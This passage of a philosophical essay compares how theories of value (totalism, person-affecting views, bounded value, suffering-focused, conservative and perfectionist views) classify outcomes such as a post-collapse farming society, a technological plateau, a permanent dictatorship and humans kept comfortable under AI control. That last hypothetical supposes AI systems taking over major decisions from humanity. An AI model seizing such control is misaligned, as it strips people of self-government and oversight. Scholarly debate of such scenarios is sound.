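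Forecasters could also replace some of the vague terms with measurable quantities. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of national income that goes to AI systems, rather than to workers or owners of capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. A forecaster could estimate the chance that humans make fewer than 1% of such decisions in 2100, and separately the chance that more than a billion humans are alive then. Forecasters could still disagree about which of those worlds is a catastrophe, but they would at least be forecasting the same events.

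## What survival is worth on different theories of value

Forecasters who agree on how many people will be alive in 2100 and who will make the important decisions may still disagree about whether that outcome is a catastrophe, because they hold different theories of value. Such a theory usually places each of the four test cases on a scale that also includes extinction and a free civilisation that settles space. A case close to extinction on that scale should be classed with it. But some theories do not put extinction at the bottom of the scale, and others cannot fit all the cases on a single scale.

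### Totalism

On totalism, the value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. Zero welfare separates lives worth living from lives that are not, so adding a life above zero makes the outcome better and adding one below zero makes it worse.

If the farmers' lives are worth living, the farming society is better than extinction, and the plateau is better still. But both keep a negligible share of what humanity could have had by settling space, so a totalist who uses that benchmark must call both existential catastrophes. Life on the plateau could still be good. A comment in *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one may sound barren, even though our own world without its harm and pain might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible.

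Life without modern medicine or reliable harvests could be hard enough to have negative value. If a life on the plateau is worth 1 and a farmer's life is worth −0.5, the farming society's 10^16 lives add up to −5 × 10^15, which is worse than extinction. If the plateau is the benchmark, extinction loses 100% of the value and the farming society loses 105%. If the benchmark is the settlement of space, the two losses differ by less than one part in 10^16. For a totalist, the quality of the farmers' lives therefore hardly affects whether the outcome counts as an existential catastrophe, but it does determine whether their survival is better than extinction.

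On critical-level views, which Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) describes, a life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds some positive level. If that level is 0.3 and each farmer's welfare is 0.2, each farmer's life subtracts 0.1 from the total value. The farming society would then be worse than extinction even if every farmer was glad to be alive.

The dictatorship is harder to place because it has a 1% chance of being overthrown. Suppose the regime never leaves Earth and rules ten billion people at a time for a billion years, and each subject's life is as bad as a life on the plateau is good. The misery cancels out 10^17 good lives. But if people who overthrow the regime go on to settle space, a 1% chance of 10^32 good lives is worth 10^30 good lives, ten trillion times as many. A totalist must therefore prefer this dictatorship to extinction, but still count it as an existential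 catastrophe because it destroys 99% of the expected value.

The preference reverses if the regime also settles space. Suppose a free future is worth 100 and the regime has as many miserable subjects as a free civilisation would have had happy citizens. The expected value is then 0.01 × 100 − 0.99 × 100 = −98, compared with 0 for extinction.

A totalist judges the case of the preserved humans mostly by what the AI systems do with the rest of the universe, as would someone who takes the impartial view described earlier.

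### Person-affecting views

*The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas 2019) examines the Asymmetry, a principle closely related to person-affecting views, which count an outcome as worse only if it is worse for someone. The principle applies when we can create extra people without affecting anyone who will exist anyway. It says we ought not to create them if they would certainly have bad lives, but if they would certainly have good lives, we may create them but don't have to. The usual reason is that a person with a bad life is our victim and can complain about what we did, whereas nobody can complain about never having existed.

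On this principle, the 10^32 people who might have lived in space do not make the plateau a loss. But suppose a collapse kills seven of the eight billion people now alive and leaves a billion farmers. If only deaths among people alive now count, and all count equally, the collapse is seven-eighths as bad as extinction. The farmers born later have no complaint as long as their lives are worth living, since most of them would never have existed without the collapse.

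This collapse passes the 50% threshold in Greaves's inequality, which compares the value lost in an event with the value lost in extinction. It would still pass if civilisation recovered within two centuries, because recovery would come too late for those who died. Extinction is therefore a poor benchmark on this view, since using it would put many recoverable disasters in the same class as the end of humanity.

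Person-affecting views differ on whether we have a duty to bring about happier lives if different people would live them. We generally do on a *wide* view, but not on a *narrow* one. The plateau is therefore no loss to future generations on a narrow view, while a wide view can give a more counterintuitive result.

Thomas sketches a wide rule for choosing between two futures. It first compares the total welfare that the people who exist in both futures would have in each. It then compares equal numbers of people from each future who exist only in that future. Any people left over in the larger future count only if their lives would be bad.

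Suppose that a life on the plateau is worth 80 and a life in a civilisation that settles space is worth 100. The rule matches the plateau's 10^17 people with an equal number of settlers, each 20 better off, so the plateau's total shortfall is 2 × 10^18. When extinction is compared with settling space, the settlers are all unmatched and have good lives, so the only loss is to people alive today. If eight billion people each lose 50, the total is 4 × 10^11. Compared with settling space, the loss from the plateau is therefore five million times the loss from extinction. Yet the same rule ranks the plateau above extinction, because on the plateau nobody has to die now.

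Thomas does not discuss the plateau, but the example shows that the rule's comparisons do not fit on one scale. Anyone who uses the rule cannot say what fraction of the future's value the plateau loses, and Greaves's test requires that fraction.

The Asymmetry gives full weight to future people whose lives are bad. On this view, the dictatorship has far more victims than any ordinary disaster because each generation adds billions more. Thomas concludes that a great many views will support efforts to reduce the number and severity of bad future lives.

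Some philosophers go further and argue that the Asymmetry favours extinction, because even the plateau would contain some miserable people. Their lives would count against continuing, while the happy lives would count neither for nor against it. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, replies that this argument assumes that a bad thing plus a neutral thing is always bad, which defenders of the Asymmetry have independent reasons to deny. Thomas similarly suggests that good lives can justify creating some bad ones alongside them, even though they can't require us to do so.

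People alive now may also have more to lose than these comparisons suggest. Bostrom points out that with mature technology, people could repair their bodies or run their minds on computers, and so live as long as their resources allowed. He argues that even on a person-affecting view, we should therefore judge a mature civilisation by its prospects over the whole remaining life of the universe.

A similar argument applies to the plateau. Bostrom's later paper on superintelligence uses figures of 40 remaining years at present and 1,400 with much better medicine. If that medicine would certainly arrive in time without a halt to progress, people alive today would lose 97% of their remaining lives to the halt, nearly as much as if they were killed. If it had only a 10% chance of arriving in time, they could expect 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years without the halt, so they would lose 77%. On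 a person-affecting view, the plateau can therefore be very bad, but because of what living people lose, not because of the people who might have settled space.

On a person-affecting view, the preserved humans lose little if the AI systems keep them comfortable, and they may gain if the systems also cure their diseases. Machines in other galaxies matter on this view only if they suffer.

### Bounded value

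The plateau has negligible value on totalism because value grows in proportion to the number of good lives. On a bounded view, value grows towards a limit instead. *Beyond Existential Risk* states one version, bounded total utilitarianism, as V = f(S), where S is the sum of everyone's welfare and f is a function that always increases but never exceeds an upper bound.

The intuitive support comes from a future that MacAskill and Assadi call "Common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live at any one time, on Earth or beyond it, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody. War has ended, science advances safely, nature has recovered, and animals and artificial minds suffer very little. Suppose humanity could trade a guarantee of this future for a 0.1% chance of an even better one and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. MacAskill and Assadi's common-sense intuition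 is that no future would be good enough to justify this gamble.

If extinction is worth 0, refusing the gamble implies that Common-sense utopia has at least a thousandth of the better future's value. This is much weaker than claiming that it has most of that value, which would also require refusing a 50% chance of the better future. But on totalism, even a thousandth is too high. If Common-sense utopia lasts for a billion years and people live for a hundred, it contains 10^18 lives, one part in 10^14 of Bostrom's lower bound for biological humans in space.

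The plateau has a tenth of this population and no further progress, so even someone who is satisfied with Common-sense utopia may not be satisfied with it, depending on where the bound lies. The table uses the hyperbolic tangent, which MacAskill and Assadi mention as an example of f, and treats all lives as equally good. Each row sets the bound so that one of the societies reaches 80% of it. Forethought gives Common-sense utopia that score in an illustration of bounded views.

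| Society that reaches 80% of the bound | Farming society | Plateau | Common-sense utopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense utopia | 1% | 11% | 80% |
| Plateau | 11% | 80% | Nearly 100% |
| Farming society | 80% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

In the first row, a good society of a hundred billion has most of the value of the best future, yet the plateau loses 89% of the best future's value. That loss is modest if the bound is about ten times lower. Ten billion preserved humans living for a billion years get the same score as the plateau, provided the AI systems do nothing good or bad elsewhere. Bounded value can therefore support the view that comfortable survival is very different from extinction, but only if the bound is low enough.

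MacAskill and Assadi reject bounded value as a defence of maxipok, and some of their objections also weaken the support that bounded value gives the plateau. If f applies to all the welfare in the universe, what we ought to do today depends on how well ancient societies and distant aliens fared, which seems absurd. And if the universe already contains a vast number of beings, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, f is almost a straight line, so the plateau again seems to have very little value compared with settling space.

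One way out is to bound the difference that humanity makes, but the bound then needs to allow for bad futures. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a hell in which the solar system's resources support a huge number of beings in excruciating pain. They find it plausible that a hell ten times as large would be ten times as bad. If so, value has no lower bound even if it has an upper one. About 10^22 star systems are within reach, so the worst possible future could be more than 10^22 times as bad as Common-sense utopia is good. Even a tiny chance of that future would then make humanity's survival bad in expectation.

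One natural bounded view totals good and bad things separately. Forethought calculates that, on this view, misery in only one star system out of 10^22 would keep the future below half of its maximum value. A comfortable population of preserved humans would therefore do little to offset even a tiny amount of cruelty elsewhere. These objections make bounded value hard to accept as a complete theory, but they do not explain why the gamble against Common-sense utopia seems so clearly wrong.

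### Outcomes worse than extinction

According to negative utilitarianism, one outcome is worse than another if it contains more suffering, and no amount of happiness can compensate. By this standard, all four test cases look worse than extinction, because even people with good lives feel pain. Mogensen notes that this doesn't automatically follow, since animals would go on suffering after humans died out. He also says that few contemporary philosophers take negative utilitarianism seriously.

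More moderate views allow happiness to outweigh suffering but give suffering extra weight. On these views, the plateau can still be good, while the value of the farming society depends on how hard the farmers' lives are. The dictatorship is much worse than on totalism, but extra weight alone may not make it worse than extinction. In the earlier example of a regime confined to Earth, a 1% chance of settling space was worth ten trillion times as much as the regime's misery was bad, so suffering would have to count about ten trillion times as much as happiness to make the regime worse than extinction. Many people would judge it worse without accepting such a weight, because they deny that the happiness of people in distant galaxies can make up for a billion years of other people's misery.

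A person can think some futures are worse than extinction without giving priority to suffering. Mogensen argues that on any minimally plausible moral view, it would be better for humanity to end if enough future lives would be very horrible. A ranking that puts extinction at the bottom is therefore wrong on nearly every theory. Bostrom's chart of risks stops at "crushing" severity, which includes death, but he says in a note that a "hellish" category could be added for states much worse than death.

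Cotton-Barratt and Ord wanted their definition of existential catastrophe to cover every extinction. Rozendal points out that it may not, because an extinction that prevents a future of mostly suffering does not reduce expected value. The dictatorship that spreads through space has a 1% chance of falling. If a free future is worth 100 and a continuing dictatorship is worth −100, the expected value is −98. Painless extinction would raise that to 0, so it would count as a gain by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's standard. In practice, people living under such a regime could not be sure that its chance of falling was as low as 1%, and extinction would remove that chance for good. With these values, survival is better than extinction if the regime is more likely to fall than to last.

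In the case of the preserved humans, someone who gives priority to suffering would worry more about even a small chance that the AI systems create large numbers of suffering minds than about the humans' loss of control.

### Continuity and unfinished projects

Unlike the theories so far, Adams's view of humanity's future as a shared project gives weight to the survival of a culture for its own sake. In the passage Bostrom quotes, Adams argues that the shape of human history matters in addition to how well each generation lives, and he values cultural traditions "in all their accidental historic and ethnic diversity".

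Bostrom infers that Adams's view gives us a strong reason to avoid existential catastrophes, because they would end the human project or drastically limit its development. Extinction is the clearest case. The preserved humans keep much that Adams values, including their families and traditions, but they can build a more just society only within limits that the AI systems set. The farmers might pursue justice and philosophy for a billion years, but their science would be much more limited. The dictatorship blocks nearly all of the project.

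In *Why worry about future generations?*, Scheffler (2018) argues that our existing attachments give us reasons, independent of any duty to do good, to want the chain of human generations to continue indefinitely "under conditions conducive to human flourishing". Crocker (2021) lists Scheffler's four kinds of reasons as love, interest, valuation and reciprocity. In another essay, Scheffler writes that we depend on later generations for our own lives to flourish.

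In *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler conjectured that much of what we do would lose its value for us if we knew that humanity would not outlive us. According to Blumenthal-Barby's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values*, this includes research in science, technology and medicine. A cancer researcher whose cure will take a century to develop would have little reason to continue if everyone were going to die in fifty years.

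This gives different answers for different activities. If civilisation were about to collapse into the farming society, the cancer researcher would lose almost as much as if extinction were coming, since the farmers could never make the drug. Someone who teaches children folk songs would lose much less. On the plateau, both could carry on, although the researcher's work could not advance past the point where progress stops.

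Scheffler's flourishing condition rules out the dictatorship. The preserved humans may meet the condition, since comfortable people can raise families and pass on their culture, but not if flourishing requires self-government. Scheffler also says we care about the survival of an unbroken "causal and temporal chain of generations". Crocker doubts that the usual causal links matter so much, and argues that we would still care about later people if their connection to us were quite unfamiliar. Suppose AI systems let humanity die out, later grew new people from stored cells, and taught them human languages and music. This would break the ordinary chain of generations, but on Crocker's view we might still have Scheffler's reasons to care about the new people.

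People guided by attachment also weigh numbers differently from totalists. In a review of Scheffler's book, Greaves calculates that raising the chance of imminent extinction by 0.00001% is about as bad, in terms of welfare, as killing 10% of the population throughout the next century. Few people's attachments would lead them to treat a one in ten million change in risk as equivalent to hundreds of millions of deaths. Someone guided by attachment can, without contradiction, fear the collapse and what it would do to their own world far more than the small added risk of extinction.

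The philosopher G. A. Cohen defends a view more favourable to survival. As Mogensen quotes him, conservatives in Cohen's sense "exhibit a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when they could replace it with something better. On this view, we should value a cathedral or a language for itself, and not only for the beauty it adds to the world. Frick extends this to humanity, which he thinks is worth preserving because of its unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities. That would explain why many people want humanity to continue without wanting the population to be as large as possible.

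The plateau is close to ideal on Cohen's view, since it preserves present culture for a billion years. The outcome with preserved humans also rates well, provided that the AI systems keep their culture alive and not merely on display. The farming society is much worse, because the collapse destroys libraries, cities and ways of life, though humanity survives. Cohen has little reason to mourn scientific discoveries that nobody has made, because there is nothing yet to preserve. Stability does not count in the dictatorship's favor, since Cohen does not think conservatives should protect unjust social arrangements.

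Mogensen doubts that conservatism justifies preserving humanity. He cites the philosopher Robert Nozick, who wrote that after the Holocaust the end of humankind would no longer be a special tragedy. Conservatism may also count against humans, because they have destroyed so many species and ecosystems. If species and ecosystems deserve preservation in their own right, humans already threaten them in much the way that people fear AI will threaten humans.

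Combining conservatism with the Asymmetry raises another difficulty. Mogensen compares three outcomes. In A, one person has a welfare of 5. In B, that person has 6 and a second person exists with 1. In C, both have 5. If adding a good life makes an outcome neither better nor worse, C is not better than A. But C is better than B, because the same two people have more total welfare and share it equally. So B cannot be better than A, even though it benefits the first person and adds a life worth living. The second person's life cancels the first person's gain. The good lives that follow from humanity's survival might likewise cancel the value of preserving humanity.

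People who value achievement have stronger grounds to object to the plateau. On perfectionism, as Mogensen describes it, excellence in pursuits such as art, science, politics and sport is valuable whether or not it makes anyone happy. The philosopher Thomas Hurka discusses a principle on which the first proof of a theorem or the first ascent of a mountain is worth the most, and the value of repeating it falls towards zero. A billion years on the plateau would allow a great deal of repetition. The farmers would have fewer new achievements open to them, and people kept in comfort by machines might attempt very little.

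If perfectionists judge history by its *average* level of excellence, which Hurka finds more plausible than judging it by the total, these futures could even be worse than extinction. Mogensen draws a comparison with the film director Francis Ford Coppola, whose career might have been a greater achievement overall if it had ended after his four best films. But a decent life on a farm doesn't seem to spoil human history the way a weak late film might spoil a director's career, so averaging is hard to accept for history as a whole.

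### The verdicts compared

The next table assumes that space settlement is the benchmark for totalism and that lives on the plateau are worth living.

| Theory | Farming society | Plateau | Dictatorship | Preserved humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totalism | Existential catastrophe; worse than extinction if lives are below zero | Existential catastrophe, but better than extinction | Existential catastrophe; worse than extinction if misery spreads through space | Depends on what the AI systems do with space |
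| Person-affecting views | Terrible for those who live through the collapse | No loss to people never born; perhaps a great loss to people alive now | Terrible for every generation | Small loss if the comfort lasts |
| Bounded value | Depends on the bound | A modest loss if the bound is low | Can be far worse than extinction if badness has no bound | Like the plateau, unless there is suffering elsewhere |
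| Priority to suffering | Depends on how hard life is | Good on moderate views; worse than extinction on the strictest | Worse than extinction on many versions | Depends on whether the AI systems create suffering |
| Adams | The project survives but loses much of its science | The project continues with less scope | The project is blocked | Traditions survive; control over the project does not |
| Scheffler | The chain continues; much research loses its point | The chain continues | The chain continues without flourishing | Unlike extinction, if people flourish |
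| Cohen | Great loss of existing culture | Close to ideal | Not worth preserving | Unlike extinction, if the culture stays alive |
| Perfectionism | Loses most future achievement | Loses achievements that need new technology | Probably loses most achievement | Loses much if comfort replaces effort |

The dictatorship is a disaster on every theory in the table, though not always for the same reason, so people can agree to prevent it without agreeing on what makes it bad. The theories differ most on the plateau. It is a nearly total loss for a totalist but close to ideal for Cohen, so anyone who calls it an existential catastrophe is taking a side on a question of value.

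Someone unsure which theory is right might average an outcome's value across theories. Forethought considers a person who divides their confidence equally among one unbounded view and two bounded ones. On a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1, Common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on each bounded view. The average is about 0.53, which suggests that Common-sense utopia keeps roughly half the value of the best feasible future.

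This average treats the gap between extinction and the best future as equally large on all three views. Forethought thinks the most plausible ways of comparing theories make the gap larger on the unbounded view. If it is a hundred times as large, Common-sense utopia is worth (100 × 0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) ÷ 102, or less than 2% of the best future. The unbounded view then largely determines the answer, even though the person gives it only a one-third chance of being right. *Beyond Existential Risk* warns that this way of comparing theories can favour whichever theory implies the highest stakes, however unlikely it is.

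## The objection that the broad definition assumes one ideal of the future

Whether the plateau is an existential catastrophe depends on which theory of value one uses. Cremer and Kemp argue that the field has nearly always used the same theory. They think that defining existential risk by loss of value ties the study of a danger everyone faces to the values of a small and powerful group.

### The techno-utopian approach

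Cremer and Kemp call the field's founding outlook the "techno-utopian approach". It combines total utilitarianism, transhumanism (the view that moving beyond present human biology is valuable) and strong longtermism (the view that, at least in some situations, we should choose whatever we expect to be best for the far future). People who take this approach believe that a future with the most advanced possible technology could contain enormous value. They conclude that failing to reach it would be an existential catastrophe and that we have an overwhelming duty to prevent that failure, even by exceptional means. Cremer and Kemp present the approach as an ideal type, like "capitalism", so an individual writer may accept only parts of it.

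Cremer and Kemp's evidence that the approach is unrepresentative is uneven. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, and only some of those can be total utilitarians. Of the 760 people who responded to a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. These figures describe who joins such an association, but Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many other people would accept transhumanist ideas if asked. They also think many people would find it unintuitive to put nuclear extinction in the same class as a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology. That seems likely, though Schubert and colleagues did not ask about it in their surveys.

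An unpopular view can still be true, as Cremer and Kemp accept. Their concern is that nobody knows which moral theory is right, and that researchers who advise governments on behalf of humanity take a risk by relying on a single contested one. They propose separating four subjects that the usual definitions run together:

- Extinction ethics: whether human extinction would be good or bad, and why.
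- Existential ethics: how good different forms of society are, now and in the distant future.
- Extinction risk: what makes human extinction more or less likely.
- Catastrophic risk: what causes global catastrophes and how probable they are.

A volcanologist could then estimate the chance of an eruption that ruins a decade of harvests without deciding whether the farming society is a failure. Cremer and Kemp suggest that existential ethics start with dystopias that most theories reject, because agreeing on humanity's potential would be harder. That list would probably include the dictatorship from the start but might never include the plateau.

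### Critics who prefer a smaller world

Émile Torres, who formerly published as Phil Torres, objects to what longtermists include in "our potential". In the 2021 Current Affairs article *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, Torres lists subjugating nature, maximizing economic productivity, replacing humanity with a "posthuman" species, and creating a vast population that lives in computer simulations across the universe. If that is our potential, people who stay on Earth and remain human have lost nearly all of it, however well they live.

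Torres thinks this ideal also makes present suffering look trivial. Suppose we could either lift a billion people out of extreme poverty or benefit 0.00000000001% of the 10^23 people who might one day live in our supercluster. The second option would benefit ten billion people, so a longtermist who only counts beneficiaries should choose it. In another essay, excerpted in The Living Library's *Against longtermism*, Torres writes that on a cosmic view even a climate disaster that cut the population by 75% for two thousand years would be a small blip.

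Defenders reply that Torres quotes selectively. Torres cites Bostrom's description of a recoverable collapse as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* points out that Bostrom suggests in the next sentence that perhaps we should regard both such a collapse and an existential catastrophe as unimaginably bad. Haydn Belfield, in *Response to Phil Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, concedes many of the criticisms of Bostrom but argues that they don't apply to newer formulations, especially Ord's. Cremer and Kemp disagree. They accept that Ord's definition leaves "potential" open, but point out that the last chapter of *The Precipice* celebrates expansion into space, and that Ord never explains why a future without agriculture or cities would fall short of that potential.

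Other critics hold a different ideal of the future. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, a review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* on the philosopher Rupert Read's website, objects to using the word "stagnation" for any society without economic growth, because a steady economy can change in many other ways. Drawing on the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow, it adds that some peoples chose not to take up agriculture, others later abandoned it, and neither choice was a step backwards.

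The review compares two worlds. In World A, twenty billion people live at once, wreck everything and die out within a lifetime. In World B, a million people live in each generation for 300,000 years, ten billion in all, and never leave Earth. The reviewers prefer World B and expect longtermists to choose World A because it contains twice as many people. A totalist would choose World A if these were the only options and the lives were equally good. But Bostrom would class both as existential catastrophes, since neither reaches technological maturity. The comparison is better evidence that many people care how long humanity lasts. The farming society does far better by that measure, since it lasts more than three thousand times as long as World B.

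In *Is “longtermism” the cure or the sickness?*, Read suggests that the wisest long-term course might be "the deliberate reduction of our techno-power", leading to local small-farm societies that decide democratically which technologies to develop. Read still calls global ecological catastrophe an existential threat, and the review warns that continued growth could bring civilisation down. But both object to classing a deliberate end to industrial growth as a disaster.

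### Leaving "value" open

Greaves's preferred definition doesn't mention technology or space, and people can understand "value" in their own way. Someone who shares Read's ideal could use the same inequality to conclude that an irreversible rush into space was the existential catastrophe.

But people who share a definition may still report very different risks. Suppose two forecasters agree on the chances of four permanent outcomes: 5% for extinction, 3% for a world dictatorship, 10% for a contented society without industry, and 40% for high-technology expansion into space. The first forecaster values only expansion, so she counts the other three outcomes as catastrophes and puts existential risk at 18%. The second values only the contented society, so he counts extinction, dictatorship and expansion, and puts the risk at 48%. Anyone who sees only the totals could think the two disagree about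 how likely each outcome is.

Cremer and Kemp similarly object that abstract definitions can hide a researcher's values. They see one advantage in Bostrom's open commitment to technological maturity, because readers can recognise it and reject it. Forecasters could avoid hiding their values by publishing the four probabilities separately, which the proposed division between risk and ethics would encourage.

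A purely descriptive definition would not remove the values either. Greaves found none that covers more than extinction, but explains how someone might construct one. They would replace the value terms in an evaluative definition with descriptions of the events they believe would cause the loss. Because this relies on their own values and factual beliefs, someone else might find that the result includes harmless events and omits terrible ones. For example, Bostrom's class of permanent stagnation has a purely descriptive criterion, yet it is the class that Cremer and Kemp expect many people to reject, because it includes the plateau.

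Some critics doubt that anyone can add up the value of a future. The philosopher Alice Crary, in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), argues that the detached standpoint from which longtermists compare outcomes hides injustice, because recognising injustice requires knowledge of particular histories and institutions. If she is right, the definition is not neutral even if it lets people choose their own meaning of "value", because it still assumes that whatever they choose can be quantified. One can rank a just society above an unjust one without giving either a number, but deciding whether 50% or 90% of the value has been lost requires numbers.

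### Whether keeping options open favours technology

Bostrom replies to doubts about his ideal by arguing that our understanding of value may be confused and that we may not yet be able to imagine the best outcomes. He concludes that we should preserve and improve our ability to recognise value and steer towards it. He thinks this requires better judgement, better global coordination, more technology and resources, and values that do not become corrupted. In a note, he adds that humanity should ideally gain the means of collective euthanasia, in case long deliberation unexpectedly favours a quick end.

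Ord similarly proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp object that we cannot remove the threats to our potential before we know what it is. They concede that almost nobody wants a nuclear winter, so people could agree to prevent some disasters first. But the Long Reflection would still have to decide whether a permanent halt to technology is a threat.

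Keeping options open does favour technology in the long run, because people with advanced technology can decide to live simply, but people who have lost the ability to build spacecraft cannot decide to settle space. Bostrom says that "we ultimately need more technology, insight, and coordination".

A simple model shows when this argument holds. Suppose the best future is either an advanced civilisation or a simple one, but we don't know which. The better one is worth 1, and the other is worth 0, as is extinction. Developing advanced technology carries a 10% risk of extinction, but if humanity survives, it can work out which future is better and choose it, so the expected value is 0.9. Committing to a simple life now carries only a 1% risk of extinction but rules out an advanced civilisation. If p is our confidence that the simple life is better, the expected value of committing to it is 0.99p,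 which is higher than 0.9 only if p is above about 91%.

That threshold depends on two generous assumptions. If the worse future is worth 0.8, about 55% confidence in the simple life is enough to choose it. If the worse future is worth 0 but an advanced civilisation picks the right future only half the time, developing the technology is worth 0.45, and 46% confidence in the simple life is enough. The case for technology is therefore strongest for people who think a wrong choice would be disastrous and who trust their descendants to choose well.

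Technology also closes some options. Once people know how to engineer a deadly virus, that knowledge is hard to erase. A community that loses its land to a mine may lose its way of life well before any Long Reflection begins. Bostrom's argument doesn't require rapid growth, though, and he notes that the shortest path may not be the best. A society that lived simply for ten thousand years but kept its libraries might preserve most of the options he cares about. The review on Read's website suggests that such societies may even be better suited to reflection, because some hunter-gatherer and ancient societies seem to have made more room for it than ours does.

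Uncertainty about value also adds to the list of existential risks. Bostrom would include outcomes that we reasonably judge *might* be existentially bad, even if they would not in fact be bad. By this rule, the plateau is an existential risk for anyone unsure whether it wastes humanity's potential, but so is replacing humans with posthumans, for anyone unsure whether something irreplaceable would be lost.

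### A simple life freely chosen

Suppose that after two centuries of open debate, every country votes to live by farming and crafts. Factories close gradually and the population declines through lower birth rates, so nobody starves, and people are content. The resulting society may look much like the farming society that follows a collapse, although it began with a vote.

The vote does not change how Bostrom's scheme classifies the outcome. Giving up industry for good counts as permanent stagnation if it happens before technological maturity, and perhaps as flawed realization if it happens afterwards. Ord classes a complete renunciation of technological progress as a desired dystopia. According to Cremer and Kemp, he worries that ideology or manipulation may have corrupted people's choices, but the example rules this out.

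These people got what they wanted, so it is odd to say that they *suffered* a catastrophe. A totalist can reply that free electorates sometimes make disastrous choices, and that later generations had no vote, although people born into an industrial world had no vote either.

The expected value lost through the vote to give up industry depends on whether later generations can reverse it. If each generation lasts thirty years and has a 1% chance of returning to industry, half of such societies will return within about 2,100 years. If they then do as well as we would have done, the vote is only a delay and very little expected value is lost. Far more is lost if the voters burn the libraries or create an authority that nobody can remove, but then later generations are no longer choosing freely. For a simple life to remain a free choice for a billion years, people would have to be able to change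 course and never want to. Their lasting satisfaction would be some evidence that they had chosen well, though a totalist would still count as a loss the people who might have lived elsewhere.

In practice, a single region that kept its factories could undo the arrangement. Bostrom observes that, for the same reason, every state may have to take part in giving up a dangerous line of research. Cremer and Kemp are more hopeful, because a 1976 treaty against hostile weather modification seems to have curtailed further research. The review on Read's website also cites the bans on biological and chemical weapons. These treaties are encouraging precedents for giving up particular technologies, but none required countries to give up industry.

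### Extreme measures

Cremer and Kemp think the techno-utopian approach leaves humanity with only two options, both bad. They say humanity must either develop technologies so dangerous that only constant surveillance could make them safe, or stop and suffer what the approach defines as an existential catastrophe. Ord argues that stopping permanently would eventually leave us defenceless against natural disasters. Cremer and Kemp reply that people could build defences against asteroids and supervolcanoes without developing every dangerous technology.

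Cremer and Kemp take their main example of an extreme measure from a later paper by Bostrom on technologies that could destroy civilisation by default. Bostrom describes a world in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and officials can send drones or police to stop a suspected attack. Cremer and Kemp fear that a would-be autocrat could use such a proposal. They note that the threat of nuclear war led the United States to give the president alone the power to launch its nuclear weapons. They also cite a study that found natural disasters killed more people where governments had more emergency powers, after allowing for the severity of the disaster.

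In a column republished by Common Dreams (2021), the philosopher Peter Singer compares the danger to Marx's vision of communism, which Lenin and Stalin used to justify their crimes. He does not suggest that anyone now writing about humanity's future would countenance atrocities, but Marx did not foresee a terror in his name either. In an interview for Inverse's *The Future of Earth*, Torres worries that a believer who expects an existential catastrophe might turn to violence to prevent it.

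Bostrom says that maxipok is not an absolute principle, because there are other moral ends. He also warns that people could exploit speculative risks to justify aggression, oppressive security bureaucracies or restrictions on civil liberties, which could increase existential risk. One remedy he mentions is to keep total public fear roughly constant, so that as people worry more about existential risk, they worry less about smaller dangers such as the occasional terrorist attack.

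The broad definition itself provides some protection, because it counts permanent tyranny as a catastrophe. Suppose that worldwide surveillance would cut the chance of extinction from 3% to 1% but raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 1% to 5%. Existential risk would fall from 3% to 1% if only extinction counted, but it would rise from 4% to 6% under the broad definition.

This protection does not extend to temporary harms. A massacre from which humanity recovers counts for very little under either definition. Narrowing the definition to extinction would not remove the pressure towards extreme measures, because that pressure comes from multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous numbers of future lives. One of the calculations Torres finds most troubling, by Greaves and MacAskill, is about extinction alone. If 10^14 lives are still to come, reducing the risk of extinction by a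 millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives.

Crary says that even longtermists who oppose extreme measures offer "frighteningly few safeguards" against them. Bostrom's warning about oppression is a weak safeguard, since it will not restrain someone who is sure that this time the measures will work. Cremer and Kemp would submit proposals to deliberative assemblies of ordinary citizens. They think these assemblies would almost never agree to sacrifice a billion living people for a minute improvement in the odds of a distant utopia. Singer favours ways of reducing extinction risk that also benefit people now and in the near future. Better pandemic defences would meet that condition, but compulsory cameras would be much harder to justify.

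## How the classification changes which risks come first

A definition of existential catastrophe affects what people do only if they use it to choose between actions. Consider an invented example, which does not come from the literature. Let a flourishing future be worth 100, the farming society 10 and extinction 0. A funder can pay for one of two projects:

- Action A stocks shelters so that some people would live through a disaster that would otherwise kill everyone. It moves one percentage point of probability from extinction to the farming society.
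- Action B preserves seeds and technical manuals so that survivors can rebuild. It moves one percentage point from the farming society to flourishing.

The shelters raise the expected value of the future by 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, and the manuals raise it by 0.01 × 90 = 0.9. A funder who wants only to prevent extinction will choose the shelters, because the manuals don't change the chance of extinction. A funder who wants to prevent existential catastrophe in the broad sense will choose the manuals, because the shelters only replace one existential catastrophe with another. A funder who compares expected value directly will also choose the manuals, because they add nine times as much.

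If the farming society is worth 70, the shelters gain 0.7 and the manuals 0.3, so the funder who counts value directly switches to the shelters. The funder who uses the broad definition should switch too, because a loss of 30% is not an existential catastrophe at either of Greaves's thresholds.

When both projects change the probabilities by the same amount, the 50% threshold always favors the same project as counting value directly, but the 90% threshold may not. If the farming society is worth 30, it doesn't count as an existential catastrophe under the 90% threshold, so the funder buys the shelters for a gain of 0.3 and gives up the other project's gain of 0.7.

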